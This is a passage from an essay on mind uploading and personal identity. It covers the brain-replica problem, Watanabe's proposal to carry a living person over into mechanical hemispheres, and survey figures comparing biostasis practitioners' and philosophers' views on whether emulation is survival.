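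*Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) takes the opposite view. It considers a case in which an inactive replica of a living person's brain is made and then switched on. The replica has its own subjective state, which the original doesn't share. This is hard to deny, because a person standing beside her replica wouldn't see through its eyes. But the paper also concludes that stopping a brain's activity ends that consciousness irreversibly, even if the brain later starts again. During some heart operations, surgeons cool a patient until electrodes detect no activity in her brain, and then warm her up. Few people would say that she had died and someone else had woken up. She would say that she was the same person, but her report doesn't settle the question, because a replica would say the same.

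Watanabe also thinks that someone scanned after death doesn't live on in the copy. According to Research Features, he proposes moving the person over while she is alive. Each living hemisphere would be connected to a mechanical one, which would recall and store whatever the living one recalled. When the living hemispheres died, experience would continue in the mechanical ones. He compares this to split-brain surgery, which leaves two streams of consciousness that both continue the original without any moment of death.

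The comparison brings back the problem of the two Annas, since on his account one person has two continuers. His procedure may even create two continuers, because it pairs each living hemisphere with a different machine and joins the two mechanical hemispheres only later. An unbroken stream of experience may be worth having for its own sake, but a copy of the finished machine would remember the same stream.

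### What people believe

Two surveys have asked specialists about uploading. One is the 2025 biostasis survey. The other, in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, asked professional philosophers in 2020.

| | Biostasis practitioners | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 22, of 46 invited | 1,016 |
| What they judged | Whether the best possible emulation would be revival, with continuity of experience | Whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation is survival or death |
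| Revival or survival | 73% | 27% |
| Not revival, or death | 23% | 54% |
| Unsure or other | 5% | 19% |

Both rows of opinion include people who only leaned that way. Of the 22 practitioners, 13 mostly or fully expected revival and four mostly or fully expected the reverse. The practitioners were mainly speakers at a biostasis conference and contacts of people already in the field, so few of them were probably pessimists. The question also told anyone who didn't want biostasis to answer as a particular person who had signed up for it might. Some of the 73 per cent may therefore have been guessing a friend's opinion.

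The philosophers were more optimistic about teletransportation, in which a machine rebuilds the traveller out of new matter, than about uploading. Of the 1,575 who answered the teletransportation question, 35 per cent chose survival and 40 per cent death. Doubts about digital minds may explain why more thought of uploading as death, though not all the same people answered both questions. On personal identity in general, 44 per cent favoured the psychological view, many more than thought people survive uploading.

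These figures measure opinion and aren't evidence about what happens to Anna. None of the respondents had met an emulated person, and meeting one wouldn't have helped them answer. The answers also don't distinguish between the two questions that Anna's case separates, whether the emulation is conscious and whether it is Anna. A philosopher who chose "death" might think that the emulation feels nothing, or that it is fully conscious but is a different person with Anna's memories.
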